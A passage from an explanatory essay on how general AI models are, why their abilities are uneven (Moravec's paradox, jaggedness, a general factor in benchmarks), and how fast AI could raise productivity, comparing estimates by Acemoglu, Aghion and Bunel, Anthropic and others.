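Chen and colleagues describe a further, superhuman level of evidence, which would require revolutionary scientific discoveries. They didn't claim that models had reached it. The results of late 2026 make that level look much closer, at least in mathematics.

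The table sets the main objections beside the essay's answers. The replies come from readers of Daily Nous.

| Objection | Answer in the essay | Critic's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Models don't form goals of their own | The Oracle of Delphi spoke only when questioned, and a system like that could still be intelligent | Will Conner: general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations, and the example doesn't show otherwise |
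| Models have no body | Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech | Daniel Story: the essay defines general intelligence by what people can do, then calls it bias to count movement |
| Models make things up | People have false memories and biases too | Elisa Freschi: models make completely different kinds of mistakes |
| Models need far more data than a child | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as an equal who took one | Freschi: so large a gap suggests that children learn in a different way |
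| Models have no picture of the physical world | They need only be able to predict what would happen if circumstances differed | Ali Hasan: this ignores John Searle's argument that a system can follow rules without understanding anything |

The philosopher Tim Maudlin disputes the fourth premise. In principle, an enormous table listing a good reply to every possible message could pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. How a system produces its answers therefore matters. When a person answers well, we know a human brain is at work, but we have no such knowledge about a model.

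Maudlin is right that behavior can't prove intelligence by definition, but the table example is less persuasive as an explanation of what models do. A table contains only answers that someone has already put into it, so it couldn't contain a proof that no one had found. The same evidence counts against the claim that models only recombine their training data and so must fail on new problems, unless "recombine" is broad enough to cover what mathematicians do.

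The objection about errors matters more in practice, because an employer can plan around a worker who knows the limits of their knowledge. Another reader observed that a professor can usually say where their knowledge ends, while a model's errors are much harder to predict. That fits the experiment in which GPT-6 Astra mistook its own faulty setup for a discovery.

The essay and Epoch AI's test can both be right because they use different standards. Chen and colleagues ask whether a model has the broad competence of an individual person, and many people with general intelligence would also fail Epoch AI's tasks. They treat perfect reliability and profitability as economic demands unrelated to intelligence. Automation depends on those demands, though, so a machine could have human-level intelligence and still not be worth using in place of a worker.

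### Length and openness

Machines do best on precisely stated questions whose answers can be checked reliably. Under those conditions, they match or beat most experts in mathematics, physics and simulated diagnosis, often at a tiny fraction of the cost. People are better at handling objects, choosing what is worth doing, noticing that a result is wrong and judging what a reader needs.

Success falls as tasks get longer, but length seems to matter less than how open-ended the task is. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which Fable 5.2 directed more than 1,000 AI agents for eight days and produced a prototype operating system that runs on a laptop. The agents could keep testing whether each part worked. Epoch AI's graphic would take a designer far less time, but no program can test whether a chart makes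 its point clearly. Models may already be the better choice for long projects that can be broken into pieces a computer can check, but a person still has to review work that depends on taste or judgment, and often has to redo part of it, even when the task is short.

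## Why are machines strong at some tasks and weak at others?

OpenAI's Astra models have improved results about prime numbers that had stood for decades, but neither they nor their rivals can reliably load a dishwasher. Researchers call this mix of strengths and weaknesses uneven ability, or jaggedness. It looks strange because people who can do such mathematics can usually load a dishwasher too. The oldest explanation is based on human evolution, and newer ones are based on how developers train models.

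### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily reach an adult's level at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox.

*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes how researchers discovered that machines were strong at some tasks and weak at others. By 1965, researchers had programs that proved theorems and solved calculus problems about as well as first-year college students. In the early 1970s, they connected cameras and robot arms to their computers, and the best of these machines took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. By 1991, two desk-sized computers at Carnegie Mellon University played chess at grandmaster level, but nobody could build a reliable machine to move the pieces.

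Moravec thought evolution was the reason. Animals have needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become very good at both. Seeing therefore feels easy, even though it takes an enormous amount of computation. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are still bad at it. In the nineteenth century, William Shanks spent years calculating pi by hand to 707 digits and went wrong after the 527th.

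Moravec expected faster computers to close the gap. He forecast that robots able to do a billion calculations a second would be cleaning bathrooms and cooking meals by about 2010. A single AI chip now does roughly a million times as many calculations a second, but people still do these chores themselves, so robots must have lacked something besides computing power.

### How well has the paradox held up?

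In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has properly tested the paradox. A fair test would sample all kinds of tasks and compare how hard each one is for people and for machines. But researchers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, because they are dull. They also tend to avoid tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices, because they make so little progress on them. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they seem to confirm the paradox whether or not it is true in general.

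*CogToM* (2026) tests how well models understand other people's minds and allows a small comparison with human experts. On most tasks, models did well where the experts agreed on the answers and worse where they didn't, so people and machines found the same things hard. The main exceptions were tasks on which the experts agreed more than 90 percent of the time but models averaged only 30 to 80 percent. Models did worst on tasks about perception.

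Vision used to be a standard example of the paradox. Around 2012, programs suddenly became much better at recognizing objects in photographs after researchers began running neural networks on graphics chips. Most of the underlying ideas predated Moravec's book.

However, many visual tasks take longer than recognizing an object, which takes only a glance. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) used 85 pictures that a viewer has to search carefully, for example to follow a rope through a tangle or count the patches of cloth that match a template. Three people averaged 96.1 percent and took about half a minute per picture. The best model, GPT-5.5, got 10.6 percent. With the least reasoning it got 2.4 percent, the same as when the researchers left out the pictures. The extra reasoning raised the cost nearly a hundredfold.

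Models did better when they could write their own image-analysis programs. With these programs, Fable 5 reached 50.6 percent, at an average of 14 minutes and $7.63 per picture. But the programs often misidentified shadows and textures as parts of the pattern, and the models missed errors that a person would have seen at once. The gap may be smaller now, because Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since the study came out in July. The researchers also designed the pictures to be hard to describe in words, which makes them harder for models than most photographs.

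Robots have improved quickly as well. In September 2026 the robot maker Figure tested its Helix 2.5 system in 30 homes that its robots had never seen. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, the robots completed 56 percent of their attempts to tidy a living room, fold towels or make a bed. Figure reported this result itself, and most adults would succeed nearly every time. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that could make a new robot fold laundry without any laundry data from that robot. But Epoch AI still considers transferring skills to new settings the main obstacle in robotics, and reports that robots typically take three to ten times as long as people.

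Moravec was right that movement and careful looking would lag behind reasoning, and they have lagged for longer than he expected. Evolution explains why people underestimate how hard these skills are, but it is a poor guide to the order in which machines acquire them. Recognizing objects is a far older skill than folding towels, yet machines learned it first. A defender of Moravec could reply that folding depends on ancient hand control, but an explanation flexible enough to fit both cases makes few firm predictions.

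### Causes in training

How well a model learns a skill depends heavily on how much data exists for it. Language models learned from trillions of words that people had already written, but hardly anyone has recorded how hard to grip a wet plate. To measure the effect of such data, Figure trained a second version of Helix without the company's data on human behavior, under otherwise identical conditions. That version completed 9 percent of the chores, compared with 56 percent for the full version. Figure's *Introducing Index* calls generalization "a data problem". The comparison supports this, although the full version's failures on the other 44 percent of chores could have other causes.

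Machines are also stronger at some tasks because a computer can check the answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to use the approaches that scored well. A chess program can play millions of games and learn the result of each one immediately. *AI as Normal Technology* points out that no such process exists for legal arguments, because nobody can give fast, accurate verdicts on millions of them.

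Automatic checking helps to explain why models are better at proofs than at designing charts. But it can't be essential, because models also improved quickly on GDPval's legal briefs and care plans, which people grade. Developers can also train models on human ratings or on another model's judgment, but human ratings are slow to collect, and the judging model may share the weaknesses of the model it judges.

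Finally, most models stop learning once their developers release them. Moravec imagined a kitchen robot that kept banging its elbow on a cabinet and gradually learned to use its other arm. A current model can write itself a note about the cabinet, and such notes can help a lot, as Astra's results on the ARC games show. But the note doesn't make the model more skillful, and it helps only if the model reads it at the right moment.

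Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that Figure used the same version of its system for each chore in every house, so mistakes in the first home didn't make the robot any better at folding towels by the thirtieth. Keeping the system fixed was the right way to test it in unfamiliar homes, but a new housekeeper who managed only 56 percent of the chores would probably improve within a week.

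### The consultants and the "jagged frontier"

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), a field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues. They randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to use it. The results are now dated because they concern a model from early 2023.

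About half the consultants worked on 18 tasks in inventing and launching a new shoe. Those with AI completed 12 percent more of the tasks and worked 25 percent faster, and graders rated their work about 40 percent higher. The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands deserved investment. The researchers designed this problem so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong, because the interview notes contained details that changed the meaning of the spreadsheet. About 84 percent of the consultants without AI found the right answer, compared with 60 to 70 percent of those with it.

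Both assignments looked like ordinary consulting work. The consultants could not easily tell which one GPT-4 could handle, and many accepted a convincing wrong answer.

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found a similar pattern when they combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses came when they had to make a decision, and they did noticeably better when they had to create something.

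People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet afterward believed it had made them 20 percent faster. By early 2026 METR thought AI probably sped programmers up, but the effect was hard to measure because many of them left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

### The general factor in people

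Uneven ability in machines surprises people partly because humans who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The typical correlation between two mental tests is 0.45 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that one general factor, which he called g, explains all these correlations.

Factor analysis estimates how much of the pattern a single factor could produce. In its simplest form, it treats each person's score on a test as the sum of two parts:

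score on test j = λⱼ × g + a part specific to test j

The scores and g are in standard deviations from the average, and λⱼ, the test's loading, is how strongly the test depends on g. If the tests have nothing else in common, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings. Researchers look for the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations. If every loading is 0.7, each pair of tests has a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and g accounts for 49 percent of the variance in each test. Psychologists find that the general factor accounts for a similar share in people, 40 to 50 percent.

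The calculation doesn't show what g is. It could be a single capacity, such as how efficiently a brain works, or it could appear because each test draws on many small skills, some of which other tests also use.

### The general factor in AI models

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, applied the same method to AI. They removed near-copies from a set of 3,862 language models and compared the remaining 591 models' scores on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance, well above the human figure.

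Part of the difference comes from the tests. All 12 used text, and many had hundreds of questions, which makes the scores more precise than those of people, who get tired. But even among verbal tests, human scores correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 on average. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) later found one factor that accounted for 75 percent of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

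An AI model's rank in one subject is a good guide to its rank in another. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. It relies on this pattern to combine 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses a related method, principal component analysis, to find the weighted sums of scores that capture most of the differences between models. The first component accounted for about half the variance and gave positive weight to all the main benchmarks. The second component was barely distinguishable from chance. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers but poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all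 versions of Anthropic's Claude.

These results don't show that models have one underlying ability. In a group of children aged 5 to 15, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Release dates can similarly make AI scores on different tasks correlate, since a 2019 model is worse than a 2025 model at almost everything. Larger models also tend to score higher across tasks. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and a model's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Scores may also correlate because most language models learn from much the same text.

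In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer reduced the effect of release dates by analyzing separate periods. The first component's share of the variance was 92 percent from March 2023 to March 2024, when developers mostly improved models by making them larger. It fell to 64 percent after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length arrived. The drop could mean models have become more specialized, but the later figure comes from only four models.

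Epoch AI describes two explanations for the shared factor. In a "deep" world, a single ability drives all the scores, so improving it helps with everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case. The Claude pattern is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents didn't make those models exceptional at advanced mathematics. If the abilities are separate, models may improve very little at skills nobody trains them in.

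### What one high score predicts

If a person or model scores two standard deviations above average on one test, the best guess for a second test is 2r standard deviations above average, where r is the correlation between the two tests. For people, r is 0.5, so the best guess is one standard deviation above average, which is better than about 84 percent of people. For models, r is 0.73, so the best guess is about 1.5 standard deviations above average, which is better than about 93 percent of models.

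A high score therefore seems to predict more about a machine than about a person, but it predicts the machine's rank among other models, and a model can rank first on a test that every model fails. We can also assume more about a person's other abilities. Someone who writes excellent software can almost certainly remember last week's meeting and learn from a correction, and can usually trace a rope through a tangle. Fable 5 led most rankings for reasoning and coding when Zhang and colleagues tested it, but without tools it solved only 3 of their 85 pictures. A model's high score is most informative about tasks with similar data and similar ways of checking the answer.

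Forecasters have often been too optimistic because they judged machines as they would judge people. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who had helped write one of the first theorem-proving programs, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A person who could prove theorems could probably learn most jobs, but those programs couldn't learn any. IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, then performed poorly in practical uses that differed from what IBM had trained it for.

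The opposite mistake is to treat a weakness as evidence of a general or lasting limit. A person who can't tell a cat from a dog probably can't do advanced mathematics, but a machine's failure at an easy task shows little about its ability at a hard one. Narayanan warned against simple predictions in both directions, but he also called superhuman AI reasoning a myth. AI has since helped to settle mathematical questions that people had failed to answer for decades. Those results fit his explanation of what limits AI better than they fit his conclusion, because mathematics has the automatic checks that legal argument lacks.

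He may still be right that people take false comfort from the slow progress of robots. Figure's system completed six times as many chores because of one change in its training data, and nobody could have predicted that from the performance of the 9 percent version.

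## How fast can the gains from AI spread through an economy?

A machine's abilities don't affect the economy until people use them. Electric motors took decades to raise factory productivity because owners had to rebuild their factories first, and some researchers expect AI to spread about as slowly. Others expect it to spread much faster, because nearly everyone already owns a device that can run it and because AI can help install itself.

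### AI as a normal technology

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its largest economic effects will take decades. They call this the median outcome they expect, but don't give it a probability. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

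Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into stages. The limits in the table come partly from their later writing.

| Stage | What happens | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods, such as large language models | Computing costs, data that only real activity can supply, researchers crowding into the same popular ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | Making products reliable, learning about unusual cases from real use |
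| Adoption | A person or firm decides to use a product | Training staff, reorganizing work, the cost of mistakes |
| Diffusion | Use spreads through the economy | Laws, professional norms, the most cautious industries |

Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss a program that books travel. It has to cope with canceled flights and odd refund rules, and it encounters many of these cases only by booking real trips. But few customers want to risk their holidays while the program learns. Its developer therefore has to release it gradually, and faster chips don't make the trips happen sooner.

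### Would human-level AI change the economy suddenly?

In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the bomb worked once it had exploded, and it changed world politics almost immediately. They expect people to disagree about whether a system counts as AGI, and they expect its effects to take longer because firms would still have to build products around it and learn to use them.

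The work a machine can do also depends on what people allow. An AI system can't replace a medical researcher unless society lets it run large experiments on patients, and Narayanan and Kapoor think society should not and will not allow that. They also expect workers to move to tasks that machines can't yet do, gradually changing the content of most jobs.

They say AGI might eventually raise growth to 10 percent a year, though they think the slowest parts of the economy would hold growth back. They also admit that AI might come to improve itself without limit, which could have some sudden effects even if most industries adopted AI slowly.

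Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would be much weaker if AI could join a firm the way a new employee does, but they are extremely skeptical that AI agents will become such "drop-in replacements." Many of the delays in the table come from fitting a tool into an organization. A new employee needs less fitting in because they can use the firm's existing software, read its documents and ask a colleague when they get stuck. Epoch AI's test on its own work supports this skepticism for now, though the best model's average of 82 percent gives little reason to expect that to last through the next few years.

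### Has AI spread faster than earlier technologies?

By August 2025, 54.6 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy* notes that far fewer people had used personal computers the same length of time after their introduction. On the face of it, this is strong evidence against a slow spread.

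However, trying a chatbot is much easier than buying a computer was in the 1980s. Chatbots reached people through phones and internet connections that had taken decades to spread. The amount of work people now do differently would be a better comparison with the spread of the electric motor.

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey American workers every quarter about their use of generative AI. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, which publishes their results, shows that the share who use it for their jobs rose from 33 percent in mid-2024 to 45 percent in spring 2026. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* covers how much of their working time it affects, and the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports the figure for firms.

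| Measure of AI use in the United States, spring 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 45.2% |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 39.2% |
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 19.8% |
| Working hours in which people had help from generative AI | 6.3% |
| Working hours saved, by workers' own estimates | 2.2% |

The share of workers who use AI differs from the share of firms that do, partly because most firms are tiny and few of those use AI. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 37 percent use it. Workers may also use a chatbot without telling their employer. TechInformed reports an even higher figure from a survey of executives, in which 78 percent of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

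Estimates of AI use also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services", which left out tasks such as drafting emails. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used those answers, weighted toward larger firms, to estimate that AI use at work had slipped to 11 percent. The bureau then began asking about use in "any business function". *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which covers the next three months, found that use was 32 percent with the same kind of weighting. The apparent decline was therefore poor evidence that firms were losing interest.

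AI has reached people faster than the personal computer did, but most use is still shallow, and it has not yet changed most of their work. Among firms that have adopted AI, 57 percent use it in three or fewer business functions, such as sales or marketing. According to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), more than 80 percent of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40 percent have at least half.

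### Can AI speed up its own deployment?

AI can write the code that connects it to a firm's billing system, draft the training manual and answer the staff's questions. Earlier technologies such as the electric motor, which required firms to redesign their factories, could not help with their own adoption.

AI's help with programming could be valuable because connecting AI to a firm's own systems is often expensive. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), lists this as one of two costs that decide whether a firm should use AI, along with the cost of running the model. If a firm is waiting for programmers, AI can shorten the wait.

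Narayanan and Kapoor think that products and their use will still spread at human speed, even if AI methods improve extremely quickly. Many of the steps between a new method and its widespread use require people to agree. AI could draft a rule that lets one radiologist, instead of two, read each mammogram, but health authorities would still have to accept it. They would want evidence like that from Sweden's breast screening trial, which took years to collect.

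AI will save more time in some industries than in others. An online shop, unlike a hospital, can change how it works in a week without asking anyone. New firms can also organize themselves around AI from the start and take customers from slower rivals, but this is harder in industries where a newcomer needs a license, expensive buildings or a long safety record.

### Will skills carry over to costly tasks?

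Cotra challenged the idea that the need for real-world trial and error limits how fast AI can spread. Developers can collect almost unlimited data from games, computer code and simulations, where mistakes do little harm. If skills learned there carry over to messy tasks such as booking flights, developers won't need years of practice with real customers.

Narayanan agreed that this would count heavily against his view. He added that the consequences of errors matter as well as the supply of data. A research tool that writes a flawed report wastes some of the reader's time, but a shopping agent that orders the wrong thing wastes money. Cotra asked about an agent that could plan a wedding reliably but was still too slow and expensive to sell. Narayanan said it would be "super convincing", because he expected the cost to fall soon. As of 2025, he had seen no sign that more computing alone would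 make agents reliable.

The evidence since then is mixed. Some skills transfer, such as folding laundry with an unfamiliar robot. But OpenAI's agents still fail more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research assignments. Models have become much more capable but are still not reliable enough for work in which every mistake has serious consequences.

Cotra and Narayanan were also asking different questions. Narayanan was asking how long AI would take to reach the most cautious hospital or law firm, while Cotra wanted to know how soon drastic effects could appear anywhere, perhaps after AI companies had used AI mainly to build better AI for several years. Narayanan said he would substantially change his views if those companies began to let AI lead teams and control large purchases.

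### Acemoglu's estimate and one ten times as large

Economists have also estimated how much AI could add to productivity over ten years. The lowest well-known estimate comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. He relies on Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, a small improvement in one part of the economy raises total productivity by the percentage cost saving there times that part's share of the economy. For example, if AI cuts costs by 10 percent in 5 percent of the economy, total productivity rises by about 0.5 percent.

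His calculation multiplies four numbers, as Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, set it out:

1. Tasks that AI could affect account for 19.9 percent of GDP.
2. Firms would find AI worth using for 23 percent of those tasks. This leaves 0.199 × 0.23 = 4.6 percent of GDP.
3. In the remaining tasks, AI saves 27 percent of labor costs.
4. Labor accounts for 57 percent of the cost of these tasks, so the total saving on them is 0.27 × 0.57 = 15.4 percent.

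The gain in total factor productivity is 0.046 × 0.154 = 0.7 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel use the same formula and get a gain almost ten times as large.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | How many times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI could affect | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those worth using AI for | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labor costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
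| Labor's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.7%** | **6.8%** | **About 10** |
| **Extra TFP growth a year** | **0.07 points** | **0.68 points** | **About 10** |

The estimates differ most in the share of tasks. Acemoglu takes his figure from a study of which tasks language models could speed up, while Aghion and Bunel take theirs from a study of the human abilities each job needs. The second study counts tasks without weighting them by their share of GDP, and AI can have an ability that a job needs without being much help in that job.

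Aghion and Bunel have the better argument on the second input. The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision and reflects what was profitable at the costs of the time. Acemoglu in effect assumes that ten years of falling computing costs won't raise that share. Aghion and Bunel assume that these costs fall by 22 percent a year, which raises it to about half. Changing only this input would double Acemoglu's result to 0.15 points a year.

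The estimates of cost savings differ because they use three early experiments differently. Acemoglu averages a 40 percent gain among people doing writing tasks with a 14 percent gain in customer service. Aghion and Bunel use a later customer service figure of about 25 percent and add a 56 percent gain among programmers, which Acemoglu left out because the task was so narrow. All these experiments used AI from 2023 or earlier. Today's models can do far more, but applying results from tasks that suit chatbots to 60 percent of the economy would have been optimistic even with better models.

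*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu leaves out the most important ways AI could raise growth, especially by speeding up research. Aghion and Bunel also leave research out of their calculation. They expect the gains they count to stop once the whole economy has adopted AI, whereas faster research could raise the growth rate permanently. Even their higher estimate therefore describes benefits on the scale of electricity's, not a lasting acceleration like that of the industrial revolution.

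### Anthropic's estimate from recorded conversations

To avoid relying on a few experiments, Anthropic had its model Claude read 100,000 conversations with users and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. By these estimates, AI typically cut the time by about 80 percent. Applied to the whole economy, that saving would add 1.8 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour. Allowing for failed tasks, and for slower tasks that hold up the rest, lowers the figure, and *AI Economics* (2026) gives Anthropic's range as 0.7 to 1.8 points.

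The conversations don't show how long people spent checking and correcting the result. They also come from people who chose to use Claude for those tasks, presumably because they expected it to help. Claude itself estimated the time saved, and Anthropic had no measured times to check this against. But the estimate could also be too low, because it assumes that models never improve and leaves out new products and faster research.

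When total factor productivity (TFP) rises, firms also invest more, so output per hour rises by more than TFP does. Dividing extra TFP growth by labor's share of income, 0.57, roughly converts it to extra growth in output per hour, so that the main estimates can be compared.

| Estimate | Extra growth in output per hour, points a year |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.12 |
| OECD economists, 2024 | 0.4–0.9 |
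| Aghion and Bunel | About 1.2 |
| The same OECD economists, 2026 | Up to about 1.6 |
| Anthropic | 0.7–1.8 |
| McKinsey, 2023 | 3.5 |

The OECD range comes from *Miracle or Myth?*. An update, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), has AI raising TFP growth by up to 0.9 percentage points. The highest figure is from a review cited by Haskel and Corrado. For comparison, growth in US output per hour rose by 1.5 percentage points in the computer boom of 1995 to 2004, and only the McKinsey estimate is well above that.

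### What the statistics show by late 2026

US output per hour outside farming grew by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It has grown by 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019, as The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports.

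AI can't explain all of this increase, because the period begins three years before ChatGPT. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) concludes that most of the pickup came before generative AI spread and that AI's effect so far looks small. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the pickup disappears after adjusting for the business cycle. Alex Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, however, sees signs of AI's effect in data that statisticians revised upward in early 2026.

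AI ought to raise productivity first where people use it most, so comparing industries should help show its effect. Soto and colleagues found faster growth in industries such as finance and information, but those industries were already growing faster, and the gap had not clearly widened.

Surveys give a rough estimate of the effect. In FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the share of working hours that people say AI saves them rose from 1.4 percent in late 2024 to 2.2 percent in spring 2026, or about half a point a year. If workers used all the saved time to produce more, AI would account for roughly a quarter of current productivity growth, and its contribution would already be four times Acemoglu's forecast.

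Executives report much smaller gains. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 executives in four countries, in which 89 percent saw no effect on productivity over the previous three years. Sales per employee rose by an average of 0.29 percent, or about 0.1 points a year, which is close to Acemoglu's figure. The executives expected a further 1.4 percent over the next three years. A separate US survey in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that measured gains were smaller than those executives perceived.

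Workers may overestimate the time they save, as the programmers in METR's study did, or spend it on longer breaks. Executives may not notice when an employee finishes a report an hour early. The true effect probably lies between workers' and executives' estimates. It would then be real but too small to identify in national statistics that move by more than a percentage point from quarter to quarter.

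### Data centers and productivity

The AI boom is much easier to see in spending. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a calculation by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that investment in computing equipment and software had accounted for 92 percent of US growth in the first half of that year. But he thought that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and other industries might have made up about half of the lost growth.

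*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates a much smaller effect using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but Furman assumes that 75 percent of this went on imports. When an American company buys a $30,000 chip from Taiwan, investment rises by $30,000, but subtracting the import cancels this out, so GDP doesn't change. The domestic part raised GDP by about 0.3 percent. Adding the stock market boom, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend, brings the total to 0.6 percent.

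These gains come from building and spending, so they don't depend on how useful the data centers turn out to be. In Furman's model, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the following year if construction stopped and AI stocks lost their gains. A productivity gain would outlast the boom, because people would still have the better tools. Furman thinks such gains are beginning but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

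### Different readings of the same history

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the dispute between "transformationalists", who think AI will profoundly change society, and the "skeptics" who oppose them is less about AI than about how technology changes over time. In Fisher and Severini's view, the two camps disagree about whether a machine can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and what path technological progress follows, which are questions that expertise in building AI doesn't settle.

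Kurzweil, for example, accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but he expects a new one to take over each time, so overall progress keeps accelerating. Narayanan and Kapoor examine the same technologies individually and find that each took decades to spread. Fisher and Severini also describe an early transformationalist, the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 he derived a law of acceleration from the growth of coal production, and he later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

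Current data are consistent with both sides of the same disagreement. The share of working hours in which people use generative AI rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent in about a year and a half. It would reach half of all hours in about 30 years if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, or in about seven if it keeps growing by the same percentage.

But Fisher and Severini go too far if they mean that evidence can't help. Cotra and Narayanan disagree about history, but they still named observations that would change Narayanan's mind. A quarterly survey could also detect the difference between the two projections by spring 2029. The share of working hours would by then be about 11 percent if it grew by a constant number of percentage points, and about 15 percent if it grew at a constant percentage rate.

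## Why might automating most tasks raise output only modestly?

Even if every office already used AI, and it could do most of the work there at almost no cost, the remaining work could still limit output. A hospital with unlimited free software would still need nurses, beds and operating rooms. AI's effect on the economy therefore depends on how many such bottlenecks remain and how easily firms can work around them.

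### Weak links

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) traces the idea partly to the space shuttle Challenger. In January 1986, cold weather stiffened a rubber seal called an O-ring, and its failure destroyed the shuttle even though nearly everything else worked. The accident helped inspire a theory of production by Michael Kremer, who also built the population model that goes to infinity. In his theory, one badly done task can ruin the value of all the others.

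Jones applies this reasoning to AI. A computer can invert an enormous matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting.

Weak links also affect wages, because scarce tasks earn high returns. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet there are now more of them and they earn more. Jones attributes this to radiologists' other tasks, which can become more valuable when reading scans gets cheaper. Taxi drivers don't benefit in this way from a machine that does their whole job.

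The same logic could make AI's harms arrive sooner than its benefits. Raising output a lot requires improving nearly every task involved, but disrupting just one can be enough to halt production. Someone who used AI to hack the financial system could do great damage long before AI had made people much richer.

### A formula for the gain

A weak link matters more when other tasks can't easily replace it. Economists measure how easily tasks replace one another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If one task becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to another, firms use roughly 10 × σ percent more of it relative to the other. At σ = 0, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like car bodies and wheels. At σ = 1, firms increase their use of the cheaper task just enough to keep its share of spending constant. When σ is below 1, that share falls. Every task is also essential, so total output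 stays finite even with unlimited amounts of some tasks.

Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if machines could do some tasks infinitely well. Call those tasks group A and all the others group B. Total output Y is then given by:

Y^(−m) = aA^(−m) + bB^(−m), where m = (1 − σ)/σ

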